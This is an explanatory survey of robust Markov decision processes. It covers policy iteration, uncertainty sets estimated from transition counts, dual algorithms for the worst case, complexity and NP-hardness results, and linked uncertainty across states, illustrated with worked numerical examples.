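Robust policy iteration starts from a stationary policy and alternates two steps. The evaluation step computes the policy's worst-case value in every state. The improvement step uses those values to find the action with the highest m(a) in each state, but keeps the old action if it is already good enough. The algorithm stops when no action changes.

Suppose the machine's owner starts by running it hot, which has a worst-case value of 3.57. If the machine has that value at the next step, running it hot now gives 3.57 and running it cool gives 0.4 + 0.9 × 3.57 = 3.61, so the owner switches to cool. The worst-case value rises to 4. With this new value, hot gives 3.88 and cool gives 4, so the owner keeps running it cool and the algorithm stops after two evaluations.

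Evaluation is the harder step. An ordinary policy has one transition model and hence one set of linear equations, but here the worst model is unknown. Iyengar characterises the worst-case value as the largest v that satisfies

v(s) ≤ Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

for every state s and every p in 𝒫(s, a), where a is the action that the policy takes in s. For running hot, this means v ≤ 1 + 0.9pv for every p from 0.8 to 0.95, and the largest such v is 3.57.

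Grand-Clément observes that once the policy is fixed, only nature has decisions to make, and its problem is an ordinary MDP. The states are the same, nature's actions in a state are the distributions available there, and its rewards are the decision maker's with the sign reversed. Results for ordinary MDPs therefore apply to nature's problem. If the sets are closed, so that nature can attain its minimum, one fixed model is worst for the policy from every starting state, and value iteration can find it.

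Each round of robust policy iteration shrinks the gap between the policy's worst-case value and the best possible one by at least a factor of γ. Grand-Clément warns that a round may take much more computation than one of robust value iteration, because evaluating the policy means solving an entire MDP for nature. Iyengar says practitioners usually replace full evaluation with a few rounds of value iteration. In his random problems, robust policy iteration finished in about three rounds, slightly fewer than ordinary policy iteration.

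Linear programming, the third standard method for ordinary MDPs, is harder to extend to robust ones. It finds the smallest v that is at least as large as the one-step value of every action. In the robust version, v(s) only has to reach the lowest of each action's possible one-step values, so the condition has to hold for at least one distribution in 𝒫(s, a) instead of all of them. The permitted values of v then generally form a nonconvex region, which rules out the usual solution methods. Grand-Clément derives a convex formulation for the case in which every 𝒫(s, a) is a polytope, so Iyengar's conclusion that the approach has no tractable counterpart was too pessimistic in general.

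### Fixed or changing probabilities

The derivation so far uses the dynamic model, in which nature may choose again at every step. In the static model, nature chooses only once. Iyengar illustrates when each is suitable with the example of routing through a network with uncertain delays. A vehicle may take so long to return to a junction that traffic conditions have changed, so the dynamic model is reasonable. In a data network, a return can happen so quickly that the delays are still the same, which suits the static model.

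A stationary policy has the same worst-case value whether nature must keep one transition model or may change it over time. Allowing changes cannot raise this value, because nature can still keep the same model throughout. To show that it cannot lower the value either, Iyengar takes the robust Bellman equation for the policy and picks, in each state, a distribution that comes within ε of the infimum. Using these distributions at every step gives a fixed model, which belongs to the uncertainty set by rectangularity. The policy's value under this model exceeds its worst-case value against a changing nature by at most ε/(1 − γ). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the two worst-case values are equal.

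Nature faces an ordinary MDP of its own when the policy is stationary. Memory brings no advantage in an MDP of this kind, so nature gains nothing by varying its choices over time. Bagnell and his colleagues had already shown this equivalence between fixed and varying choices for the best stationary policy and convex sets. Iyengar extended it to every stationary policy and to nonconvex sets.

Nilim and El Ghaoui's matching result for optimal values is that the infinite-horizon game has the same value whether both players, only one, or neither must be stationary. For related models, *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) sets out to clarify how the game and static formulations are connected.

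Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, describe the distinction between fixed and changing probabilities as relevant only to models with cycles and an infinite horizon. They are right about cycles, since both assumptions give the same worst-case value if the process never returns to the same state and action. But a finite horizon removes the distinction only if each step has its own separate uncertainty set. If one unknown p governs every step up to a deadline, the two worst-case values can differ.

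For example, when six or fewer steps remain, the machine with a resale price of 5 will be worth less than 5 if it survives the present step, so nature sets p at 0.95. When seven or more remain, it will be worth more than 5, so nature sets p at 0.8. Over ten steps, the owner does best to run hot throughout, whether or not nature can change p between steps. The owner gets 6.32 if nature can change p and 6.48 if it must keep one value, in which case its best choice is 0.8. Discounting shrinks this gap quickly as the horizon grows, to 0.006 over twenty steps.

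## How are uncertainty sets built from data, and what does the worst case cost to compute?

The robust Bellman equation uses a set of next-state distributions 𝒫(s, a) for every state-action pair, and solving it iteratively requires a minimisation over each set in every round. The shape of the sets affects both how well they describe statistical error and how long the computation takes.

The data are usually counts of observed transitions. Suppose someone has taken action a in state s on n occasions, and the next state was s′ in a fraction f(s′) of them. These fractions are the natural estimate of the true probabilities, and the uncertainty set should contain f and every other distribution that could plausibly have produced it.

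### Likelihood regions and entropy balls

The standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(f‖p) = Σₛ′ f(s′) ln( f(s′) / p(s′) )

It is zero when f and p are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so D(f‖p) and D(p‖f) generally differ.

Nilim and El Ghaoui keep every distribution p under which the observed data are not too improbable. They require the average log-likelihood Σ f(s′) ln p(s′) to be at least some level β, which is the same as requiring

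D(f‖p) ≤ ρ, with ρ = Σ f(s′) ln f(s′) − β

This set is a likelihood region. To choose its radius ρ, they suggest either resampling the data or using a large-sample approximation. In the approximation, 2n·D(f‖p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where p is the true distribution and k is the number of possible next states. The radius for 95% confidence is then ρ = c/(2n), where c is the 95th percentile of that chi-squared distribution.

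The machine has two possible next states, working and broken, so c is 3.841. If it survived 90 of 100 hot runs, the radius is 0.0192 and the region runs from p = 0.831 to p = 0.949. At either end, the observed record is about a seventh as likely as it is at p = 0.9. The worst-case value of running hot is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.831), or 3.97. Running cool is worth 4, so the robust policy is to run cool. If the machine survived 180 of 200 hot runs, the estimate is the same but the region reaches down only to 0.853. The worst-case value of running hot is then 4.31, so the robust policy is to run hot. At an observed survival rate of 90%, the robust policy switches from cool to hot at about 106 runs.

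More possible next states require more data. With ten next states, c is 16.92, so the same radius requires 4.4 times as many observations. The 95% confidence level applies to each state-action pair separately and does not automatically apply to the policy finally chosen.

Iyengar swaps the arguments of the divergence and uses the ball D(p‖f) ≤ c/(2n), with the same radius. In large samples the two sets are almost identical, but at 100 runs they differ enough to reverse the decision. The lowest survival probability in the entropy ball is p = 0.836, just above the break-even point of 5/6, so running hot has a worst-case value of 4.05 and beats running cool. An exact binomial interval for 90 survivals in 100 extends down to 0.824, which suggests that the entropy ball is the more optimistic of the two sets here.

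The order of the arguments matters most for unobserved next states. If f(s′) is zero, D(p‖f) is infinite for any p that gives s′ some probability, so the entropy ball excludes every such p. After 100 survivals in 100 runs, the ball contains only p = 1, and running hot appears to guarantee 10. The likelihood region includes p as low as 0.981, which lowers the guarantee to 8.54. This is still somewhat optimistic, since a machine with p = 0.97 would survive 100 runs about one time in twenty, and the chi-squared approximation is poor so close to the boundary.

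A prior can reduce this problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe a version of the likelihood region that uses a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds some imaginary observations of each next state to the real ones. Adding one imaginary survival and one imaginary breakdown would change 100 survivals out of 100 to 101 out of 102, and then neither set would exclude a breakdown.

### Simpler shapes

Iyengar also gives two approximations to his entropy ball. The first is a chi-squared set:

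Σₛ′ (p(s′) − f(s′))² / f(s′) ≤ ρ

He calls this set conservative because it lies inside the entropy ball. But a smaller set makes a robust policy less conservative, since it gives a higher worst-case value and is less likely to contain the true distribution. For small errors, the left-hand side is about twice the relative entropy, so keeping the radius at c/(2n) lowers the confidence level well below 95%. The level is about 83% with two possible next states and about 50% with ten. Doubling the radius to c/n restores the 95% level in large samples.

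The second approximation is an L1 ball, which limits the sum of absolute differences, Σ |p(s′) − f(s′)|. By Pinsker's inequality, relative entropy is at least half the square of this sum, in either order of its arguments. An L1 ball of radius √(2ρ), or √(c/n), therefore contains both the likelihood region and the entropy ball. (Iyengar's formula has an extra factor of ln 2, which is correct for base-2 logarithms but not for the natural logarithms used in the chi-squared calibration.) A weighted L1 ball counts errors in some next states more heavily than in others.

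Nilim and El Ghaoui object that interval sets, which limit each probability separately, allow very unlikely combinations of extremes. This objection applies only when there are three or more next states, because with two, every convex set is an interval. Iyengar advises against one kind of interval set, which limits the largest single error. He says such sets have no basis in statistical theory and that setting their size is "nearly impossible".

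Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size. With k possible next states and n observed transitions, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every observed frequency lies within √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ) of the true probability. With two next states, ln(2/δ) can replace ln(2k/δ) because there is only one unknown probability. The resulting intervals are wider than those based on a large-sample approximation.

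The lower limits below all come from the same two records, with a nominal confidence level of 95%.

| Set | Lowest p, 90 of 100 | Worst-case value of hot | Lowest p, 180 of 200 | Worst-case value of hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, radius c/(2n) | 0.858 | 4.40 | 0.871 | 4.62 |
| Entropy ball | 0.836 | 4.05 | 0.856 | 4.36 |
| Likelihood region | 0.831 | 3.97 | 0.853 | 4.31 |
| L1 ball | 0.802 | 3.59 | 0.831 | 3.96 |
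| Hoeffding interval | 0.764 | 3.20 | 0.804 | 3.62 |

Running cool is worth 4 in every case. With 100 runs, running hot has a higher worst-case value than that under the top two sets, and with 200 runs it does under the top three. The owner's choice of set can therefore matter as much as doubling the data.

Unlike these sets, a Wasserstein ball takes account of which states resemble each other. It uses a distance d(i, j) between states. Moving an amount m of probability from i to j adds m × d(i, j) to a total, and the Wasserstein distance between f and p is the smallest total that turns f into p. A small shift to a neighbouring state therefore uses little of the ball's radius, even if nobody has observed that state, while a jump to a remote state uses much of it. This suits states that lie on a scale, such as degrees of wear.

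Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give no rule for setting the budget. One safe choice is half the L1 radius times the largest distance between two states, which is enough to include the whole L1 ball. This works because turning f into p means moving probability equal to half their L1 distance, and none of it has to move further than that largest distance. The resulting budget will often be far larger than necessary.

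### From many unknowns to one

Let v(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), where V is the current guess at the values. For the entropy ball, nature's problem at each state-action pair is to

minimise Σ p(s′) v(s′) subject to D(p‖f) ≤ ρ and Σ p(s′) = 1

There is one unknown for every possible next state, but Lagrangian duality reduces them to a single number. Attach a price λ ≥ 0 to the first constraint and a multiplier μ to the second:

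L = Σ p(s′) v(s′) + λ [ D(p‖f) − ρ ] + μ [ 1 − Σ p(s′) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to p(s′) to zero gives v(s′) + λ ln( p(s′)/f(s′) ) + λ − μ = 0. Solving for p(s′), and choosing μ so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

p_λ(s′) = f(s′) e^(−v(s′)/λ) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ f(s′) e^(−v(s′)/λ)

So nature takes the observed frequencies and tilts them towards next states with low values. A high λ makes departures from f expensive and the tilt slight, whereas a low λ produces a strong tilt. Substituting p_λ back into L leaves the dual problem:

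maximise over λ ≥ 0 the function g(λ) = −λρ − λ ln Z(λ)

Because the original problem is convex and f lies strictly inside the ball, the maximum of g equals the original problem's minimum. g is concave, and its slope at λ is D(p_λ‖f) − ρ. The slope is positive if the tilted distribution p_λ lies outside the ball, so λ has to rise, and negative if it lies inside, so λ has to fall. Bisection uses this test to repeatedly halve the range of possible values of λ.

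Iyengar shows that the search can start with the range from 0 to Δ/ρ, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest v(s′). No search is needed if ρ is at least −ln f(s′) for the worst observed next state s′, because the ball then contains the distribution that puts all the probability on s′, and that distribution is the worst case.

For 90 survivals in 100 runs, ρ is 0.0192. With the next-state values rescaled to 1 for working and 0 for broken, the range for λ is 0 to 52.1.

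| Step | λ | p for survival | D(p_λ‖f) | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | 0.896 | 0.0001 | lower λ |
| 2 | 13.0 | 0.893 | 0.0003 | lower λ |
| 3 | 6.51 | 0.885 | 0.0012 | lower λ |
| 4 | 3.25 | 0.869 | 0.0050 | lower λ |
| 5 | 1.63 | 0.830 | 0.0233 | raise λ |
| 6 | 2.44 | 0.857 | 0.0093 | lower λ |
| Limit | 1.77 | 0.836 | 0.0192 | stop |

With only two next states, the owner could have solved for p directly. The method is useful when there are hundreds of next states, because there is still only one λ to find.

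The likelihood region also reduces to one variable, μ, and the same steps give probabilities proportional to f(s′)/(v(s′) − μ), where μ is any number below the lowest v(s′). When μ is far below the lowest v(s′), the result is close to f, and as μ approaches it, probability concentrates on the worst next state. Bisection finds the μ at which D(f‖p) equals ρ. If the worst next state has never been observed, μ may reach the lowest v(s′) before D(f‖p) reaches ρ, and the remaining probability then goes to that state. The likelihood region can therefore allow for a breakdown after 100 survivals.

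### What the minimisation costs

For an ordinary MDP, computing the expected value for one state-action pair takes a number of operations proportional to k, the number of possible next states. Each step of the bisection takes about as many. According to Nilim and El Ghaoui, a whole inner minimisation takes on the order of k log(v_max/δ) operations, where v_max is an upper bound on the values and δ is the error allowed in the answer.

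Over N steps, they allow each minimisation an error of ε/N so that the total error stays within ε. Since the values can grow in proportion to N, the robust computation takes longer than the ordinary one by a factor of order log(N/ε). With discounting and an infinite horizon, the factor is of order log(1/ε). The closing remarks of their conference paper give N log(1/ε) for the N-step case, which does not match their own analysis and looks like a slip. They conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

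In Iyengar's experiments on random problems with 500 states, robust value iteration with the chi-squared set took between 8.2 and 8.9 seconds, compared with about 4.7 for the ordinary method, and the confidence level had little effect on the time. The gap between the two methods widened for larger problems.

| States | Ordinary value iteration (seconds) | Robust value iteration (seconds) | Ratio |
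|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 84.0 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 136.4 | 649.5 | 4.8 |

Iyengar's theory for this set predicts that the ratio grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Between 400 and 2,000 states, that logarithm rises by about a quarter, while the measured ratio more than triples. Iyengar notes that his bound might fail for larger problems and warns that his code was not optimised. At 200 states the robust method was the faster of the two, so the timings probably depend as much on the programs as on the algorithms.

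Nilim and El Ghaoui also consider an uncertainty set that is a list of K candidate distributions. Finding the worst case means evaluating each one, which multiplies the computation by K. This may be the most sensible option for a planner who has a few expert forecasts but no transition counts.

### Sorting instead of searching

The worst case over an L1 ball can be found without bisection. If the ball has radius 2σ, nature can move at most σ of probability between next states. To minimize the expected value, it adds σ to the next state with the lowest value and takes the same amount from the others, starting with the one with the highest value.

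Suppose four next states have values 2, 5, 9 and 10 and observed frequencies 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and σ is 0.25. Nature moves 0.25 of probability to the first state, taking 0.2 from the last state and 0.05 from the third. The new probabilities are 0.35, 0.4, 0.25 and 0, and the expected value falls from 6.9 to 4.95.

Zhong and Ye prove that this is optimal by comparing cumulative probabilities. When the next states are ordered by increasing value, no distribution in the ball can give the first j states a total probability above their observed total plus σ, or above 1 if that is smaller. The construction reaches this limit for every j at once. Iyengar's preprint gives a formula for the same minimum that omits a term, so the sorting rule is safer to implement.

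For interval sets, the worst-case distribution gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability by filling the lowest-valued state up to its upper limit before moving to the next. In both cases, if rewards do not depend on the next state, the states need to be sorted only once per round, and each state-action pair then needs only one pass through the sorted list.

A Wasserstein ball again leads to a problem in one variable. Given a price λ per unit of transport cost, all the probability that f assigns to state i goes to whichever state j has the lowest v(j) + λd(i, j). The dual problem is to

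maximise over λ ≥ 0 the sum Σᵢ f(i) · minⱼ [ v(j) + λd(i, j) ] − λ × budget

This function is piecewise linear, so an algorithm can find its exact maximum by checking the points where the pieces meet. Zhong and Ye compute those points once per round and reuse them for every pair with the same distances.

### Exact solutions in polynomial time

Value iteration can approximate the robust value to any desired accuracy, but in general it never reaches the exact value. Several papers in 2026 studied whether an algorithm can find the exact answer quickly. They mostly consider uncertainty sets that are polytopes, such as interval sets. L1, weighted L1 and Wasserstein balls are also polytopes, since they can be written as systems of linear inequalities with extra variables.

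An algorithm is polynomial if its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the input, which counts the digits in every probability and reward. It is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the number of states, actions and constraints, regardless of how many digits the numbers have.

Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, consider sa-rectangular uncertainty sets, where the set for each state-action pair can be any polytope of distributions. For a fixed deterministic stationary policy, Iyengar's condition for the worst-case value has one inequality for every distribution in the sets, usually infinitely many. Linear-programming duality replaces these with a short finite list, so a single linear program computes the policy's worst-case value in polynomial time.

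It follows that deciding whether some policy guarantees at least a given value is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. It also follows that robust policy iteration runs in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. The method isn't strongly polynomial, because it relies on linear programming, for which nobody has found a strongly polynomial algorithm.

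Zhong and Ye prove that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for uncertainty sets that are L1 balls, intervals, weighted L1 balls or Wasserstein balls, provided the discount factor is fixed and the rewards are known. They report that Asadi and colleagues had already shown this, with a weaker bound, for L1 balls and for sets that limit the largest error.

The proof first limits how often the policy can change. An action's gap is the amount lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, assuming the worst case throughout. The policy's total shortfall is at most the largest gap among the actions it uses, divided by 1 − γ, and each update multiplies the shortfall by at most γ. After m updates, where m is the smallest integer with γᵐ < (1 − γ)/2, the shortfall is therefore less than half of that largest gap. A policy that still used the action with that gap would have a shortfall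 of at least the whole gap, so no later policy uses it. Removing one action thus takes at most m updates, which is 29 for γ = 0.9 and 528 for γ = 0.99.

Next, they limit the work of evaluating each policy. For L1 balls and intervals, nature's best response depends only on how the next states rank by value, as it did for the machine with a resale price. Because of this property, the number of rounds that nature needs to find its best response grows only in proportion to the number of states. Weighted L1 and Wasserstein balls lack it, and the bound for them is much weaker. With S states and A state-action pairs, the totals are of order

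- (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS) for L1 balls and intervals
- (A − S + 1)(S⁷ + AS log(2 + S)) for weighted L1 and Wasserstein balls

These bounds are for the worst case, and typical running times may be far lower. For 100 states with ten actions each, the first bound is about 90 billion operations, not counting a constant factor that grows quickly as γ approaches 1.

Zhong and Ye also construct a single linear program whose solutions give the exact robust value and every optimal stationary policy. Its constraints encode a full run of robust policy iteration, with one block of variables per round. Steeply declining weights in the objective force the program to solve each round before the next. The construction shows that such a program of polynomial size exists for a fixed discount factor. In practice, it seems unlikely to outperform the policy iteration it encodes, though any advance in linear programming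 would carry over to robust MDPs.

None of these exact results cover likelihood regions or entropy balls, because their boundaries are curved. In the machine example, the lowest p solves an equation with logarithms, whose solution a computer can only approximate. Approximation to within ε therefore remains the practical standard for these sets, which have the closest link to the statistics of counts. The approximation error is hardly serious when the radius itself is based on a large-sample approximation.

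### What remains hard

A strongly polynomial algorithm for robust MDPs with arbitrary polytopes as uncertainty sets would also give one for linear programming. Whether such an algorithm exists is an open problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list for the next century. Zhong and Ye show that a robust MDP with one state, one action and a discount factor of 1/2 can encode any linear program with a bounded set of solutions. Only the reward is uncertain, and nature picks it from the possible values of the linear objective, divided by two. Since the same reward recurs forever, the robust value equals the minimum of the linear program.

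Fixing the discount factor also matters. Writing γ = 0.999999 takes only six decimal places, but the effective horizon is a million steps, so an algorithm whose running time grows with the horizon can take time exponential in the length of its input. Suilen and Pérez show that if γ is part of the input, solving robust MDPs is at least as hard as solving parity games, which are two-player games on a graph used to verify software. They let each uncertainty set contain every distribution over an action's possible successors, so nature can pick the next state and the robust MDP becomes a two-player game. The best known algorithms for parity games are slightly slower than polynomial, and whether a polynomial one exists is a long-standing open question.

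Robust MDPs are even harder to solve exactly when nature's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other, even if its choices in different states remain independent. Suilen and Pérez place this s-rectangular case in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory but possibly exponential time. Zhong and Ye give an example with three states and a discount factor of 1/2. One state gives a reward of 0 at every step and another gives a reward of 1, so their values are 0 and 2. In the third state, neither action gives an immediate reward, and nature can choose either of two sets of transitions or a mixture of them. In the first, action a leads to the state with value 0 and action b to the state with value 2. In the second, a leads to the state with value 2 and b leads back to the third state.

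The decision maker does best by randomising, choosing a with probability √2 − 1 (about 41%), which gives a robust value of 2 − √2 (about 0.59). This value is irrational even though every number in the problem is rational, so no linear program with rational coefficients can compute it exactly.

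## What happens when errors in different states are linked?

Most of the methods so far choose the worst-case distribution for each state-action pair separately. In practice, one unknown quantity often affects many transitions. For example, a tumour's growth rate affects a patient's prospects at every stage of the disease. A planner who ignores such a link replaces the true uncertainty set U with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, which Grand-Clément calls its rectangular extension. As in the urn example, the resulting guarantee is valid but may rely on a combination of errors that cannot occur.

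Some links don't change the worst case. When both of the machine's survival probabilities depend on the quality of its lubricant, poor lubricant is bad for every policy, so the worst case is p = 0.8 and q = 0.95, just as it would be if the probabilities varied separately. The robust policy is still to run hot, which guarantees a value of 3.57.

A link matters when the same change hurts one action and helps another. Suppose instead that z, from 0 to 1, measures how thin the oil is, and that thin oil is bad for hot running but good for cool running, so p = 0.95 − 0.15z and q = 0.95 + 0.05z. If nature could choose p and q separately, it would combine the hot-running risk of thin oil with the cool-running risk of thick oil.

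| Policy | Thick oil (p = 0.95, q = 0.95) | Thin oil (p = 0.8, q = 1) | Separate choices (p = 0.8, q = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hot | 6.90 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Always cool | 2.76 | 4 | 2.76 |
| Hot with probability 1/4 at each step | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.08 |

An owner who treats the two errors as independent runs hot and is guaranteed 3.57. If the owner accounts for the link, running hot at random a quarter of the time guarantees 3.79. The machine then survives each step with probability 0.95, however thin the oil is.

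### Independence across states only

The oil links two actions in the same state. A set is s-rectangular if nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in any other, though its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Formally, U is the Cartesian product of sets 𝒫(s), one for each state, and each member of 𝒫(s) gives a next-state distribution for every action available in s. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) coined the term in an article also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the set for the oil is only s-rectangular.

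The robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over q of min over P in 𝒫(s) of Σₐ q(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

where q(a) is now the probability of choosing action a. With sa-rectangularity, nature could minimise each action's term separately, so the best single action was as good as any mixture. Here one choice by nature has to serve for all the actions in the state. If the owner always runs hot, nature only has to make hot running bad. If the owner mixes, nature has to compromise, and this is why an optimal policy may have to randomise.

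Grand-Clément shows that a mixture need not contain more actions than the dimension of 𝒫(s) plus one. If a single unknown number, such as the thinness of the oil, shifts every probability in a state along a straight line, 𝒫(s) has dimension one, so two actions are enough even if twenty are available.

If the set is convex and closed as well as s-rectangular, a stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, and the order of play makes no difference. Grand-Clément exchanges the maximum and minimum in the one-step expression of the Bellman equation, one state at a time, which works because that expression is linear in q for a fixed P and linear in P for a fixed q. The product structure then lets him combine the results into a policy and a model for the whole process. He works state by state because the usual minimax theorems do not apply directly to V(π, P), which is not concave in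 the policy or convex in the model.

The worst model for the oil lies inside the set, at z = 0.88, where the probability of surviving is 0.818 when running hot and 0.994 when running cool. Every policy has the same value there, 3.79, so planning for the worst model doesn't identify the robust policy. For example, always running hot is optimal in that model, but its guarantee is only 3.57.

### When a policy can learn which model is true

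Adding the averages of an uncertainty set's members to the set can greatly change the robust value when errors are linked, but has no effect on it when the set is sa-rectangular. Grand-Clément gives an example with a fork and two other states, G and B. At the fork, one action leads to G with probability p and to B otherwise, while the other leads to B with probability p and to G otherwise. The process returns to the fork from either state, and only G gives a reward, which is 1.

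Suppose p is either 0 or 1. Then one action always leads to G and the other to B, but the decision maker doesn't know which. With γ = 0.9, someone who knew would earn 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74. A deterministic stationary policy guarantees nothing, because its chosen action might be the one that leads to B. Tossing a coin at every visit to the fork guarantees half of 4.74, or 2.37, which is the most any stationary policy can guarantee.

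A policy with memory does much better. It tosses a coin on the first visit, sees where the chosen action leads, and then knows which action to take for ever. Only the first reward is in doubt, so the guarantee is

0.9 × ( 1/2 + 0.81/0.19 ) = 4.29

Averaged over the two models, any first choice is right exactly half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 4.29.

The answer changes if nature has more freedom.

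| What nature may choose | Highest guaranteed value | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 or p = 1, once and for all | 4.29 | Toss a coin once, then use what it revealed |
| p = 0 or p = 1, again at each visit, before the action | 2.37 | Toss a coin at every visit |
| Any p from 0 to 1, once and for all | 2.37 | Toss a coin at every visit |
| A separate distribution for each action | 0 | Any |

The third row uses the convex hull of the two original models, which also includes all their weighted averages. Nature can now pick p = 1/2, which makes both actions equally good and leaves nothing to learn, so the guarantee falls by almost half. This is a serious drawback of making an uncertainty set convex in order to solve the problem. A planner who is unsure which of two hypotheses about the world is true may not want to guard against the separate possibility that each outcome is random.

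In the last row, nature can make both actions lead to B. This is realistic only if the actions are not linked as the rival hypotheses assume, or if the probabilities can change after the decision maker acts. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases of changing probabilities, according to what nature observes before setting them. If nature sees both the current state and the action, links between actions and between states have no effect, and the sa-rectangular extension gives the exact answer. If it sees only the state, the s-rectangular extension gives the exact answer. Links between states can restrict nature only if it must choose before seeing the state. Treating errors as independent is therefore a poor approximation for fixed unknown parameters, but can be exactly right for conditions that change quickly.

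A planner who accepts a small loss ε can stop using memory after some number of steps, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. That number grows without limit as ε shrinks. At the fork, one observation is enough, but in general the best policy may depend on the whole history.

### When the starting point matters

Linked errors across states cause a further problem, which Grand-Clément illustrates with a one-step example. Rewards in two states, A and B, depend on the same unknown p, which lies between 0 and 1. In state A, the better action has an expected reward of 1 − p, and the other always gives −1. In state B, the decision maker can either accept a certain reward of 0 or take a bet with an expected reward of 2p − 1.

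If the process is certain to start in B, the robust choice is to play safe, since the bet loses 1 when p = 0. But suppose the process starts in A or B with equal chance. Playing safe in B then leaves the decision maker exposed to p = 1, when A pays nothing either, so the guarantee is 0. Taking the bet half the time gives

½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = 1/4

for every p. The bet pays off exactly when A pays badly, so it works as a hedge. The same policy would have a worst case of −1/2 if the process were certain to start in B.

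Therefore, no policy, even one that uses the whole history, is optimal for every starting distribution. This problem arises only when the starting state is random. If it is known in advance, one can combine the best policies for each starting state into a single policy, since the first observation reveals which to follow. With linked states, a planner has to decide how likely each starting state is before looking for a robust policy. If p could vary independently in A and B, the hedge would not help and the guaranteed value would be 0.

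### Why one policy can be hard to evaluate

With an s-rectangular set, finding the worst model for a fixed stationary policy still means solving an ordinary MDP, with nature as the decision-maker. Without that structure, even this step is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem. The task is to decide whether a round trip can visit every town exactly once on a map of n towns joined by one-way roads.

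The proof turns the map into a robust MDP. Each town is a state with only one action, so the decision maker has no choices to make. A traveller starts at home and earns a reward of 1 at every step spent there. Nature sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads leaving each town must add up to one, as usual, but so must those of the roads entering each town, and this second condition links the states.

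Nature wants to keep the traveller away from home as long as possible. The linking condition implies that, in the long run, the traveller spends equal time in every town that the journey can reach. The average gap between visits home is therefore at most n steps. Irregular gaps are worth more to the traveller than regular ones with the same average, because discounting makes an early return gain more than a late return loses. The value is therefore at least

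1/(1 − γⁿ)

and nature can bring it down to this figure only if every gap lasts exactly n steps. That is possible only if a round trip through all the towns exists. (Nature may randomise between roads, but any such plan is a mixture of deterministic ones, and each of these would have to contain the full round trip.)

With five towns and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.44. The worst-case value equals this bound if a round trip exists and is higher otherwise. A fast method for computing worst-case values exactly would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The uncertainty set in this proof is a convex polytope, so convexity does not make the computation easy. Without the condition on entering roads, nature could choose each town's roads separately, and the worst-case value would be easy to compute.

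A short list of models avoids this difficulty. If U contains just two models, anyone can evaluate a stationary policy by solving two sets of linear equations and taking the lower value. But finding the best policy is still NP-hard in general, according to Grand-Clément. Finding the policy with the highest average value over the two models, instead of the highest worst-case value, is also NP-hard.

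### Where gradient methods stop

Gradient descent is another way to look for the worst model. It starts from a model in U and repeatedly shifts the probabilities slightly in the direction that lowers the policy's value fastest. It needs no Bellman equation, so it can be applied to sets of any shape, but it may stop at a model that is only locally the worst.

Suppose a job earns a reward of 1 if it passes two stages in turn, and one unknown temperature z, from 0 to 1, affects both. The job passes the first stage with probability 0.2 + 0.7z and the second with probability 0.9 − 0.6z. Without discounting, its value is the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.18 at z = 0, peaks at 0.33 near z = 0.61, and falls to 0.27 at z = 1. A search that starts at z = 0.7 and lowers the value in small steps moves to z = 1 and stops there, since any small change would raise the value. It returns 0.27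 as the worst case, but the true worst case is 0.18.

The rectangular extension gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, because nature can then choose the worst temperature for each stage separately. This is below the true worst-case value, so it is still a guarantee. Gradient descent gives a figure above the true value, and anyone who relies on it may get less than they expect. Starting the search from many points reduces this risk, but the NP-hardness result makes it very unlikely that any fast method can remove it for all sets.

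With s-rectangular sets, the search for the worst model cannot get stuck before reaching it, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. If a model is not the worst, changing the distributions in a single state can lower some state's value without raising any other, and even a small step towards that change lowers it. In the two-stage job, for example, moving either stage's temperature towards its own worst setting would always lower the value.

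An error in this search can also affect the choice of policy. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that several recent gradient algorithms for robust MDPs use a subroutine to evaluate a policy's worst case. If the subroutine returns a model that isn't the worst case, the algorithm improves the policy against that model instead.

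### Sets built from shared factors

Some sets keep links between states and can still be solved by dynamic programming. In a factor-matrix set, also called r-rectangular, every next-state distribution is a weighted average of r unknown distributions, the factors:

P(· | s, a) = Σᵢ uₛₐ(i) wᵢ

The weights uₛₐ(i) are known, and nature independently picks each factor wᵢ from its own set. Errors in different states are linked because many state-action pairs use the same factors. Goh and his coauthors introduced the model and used it to compare the worst-case costs of two guidelines for colorectal cancer screening.

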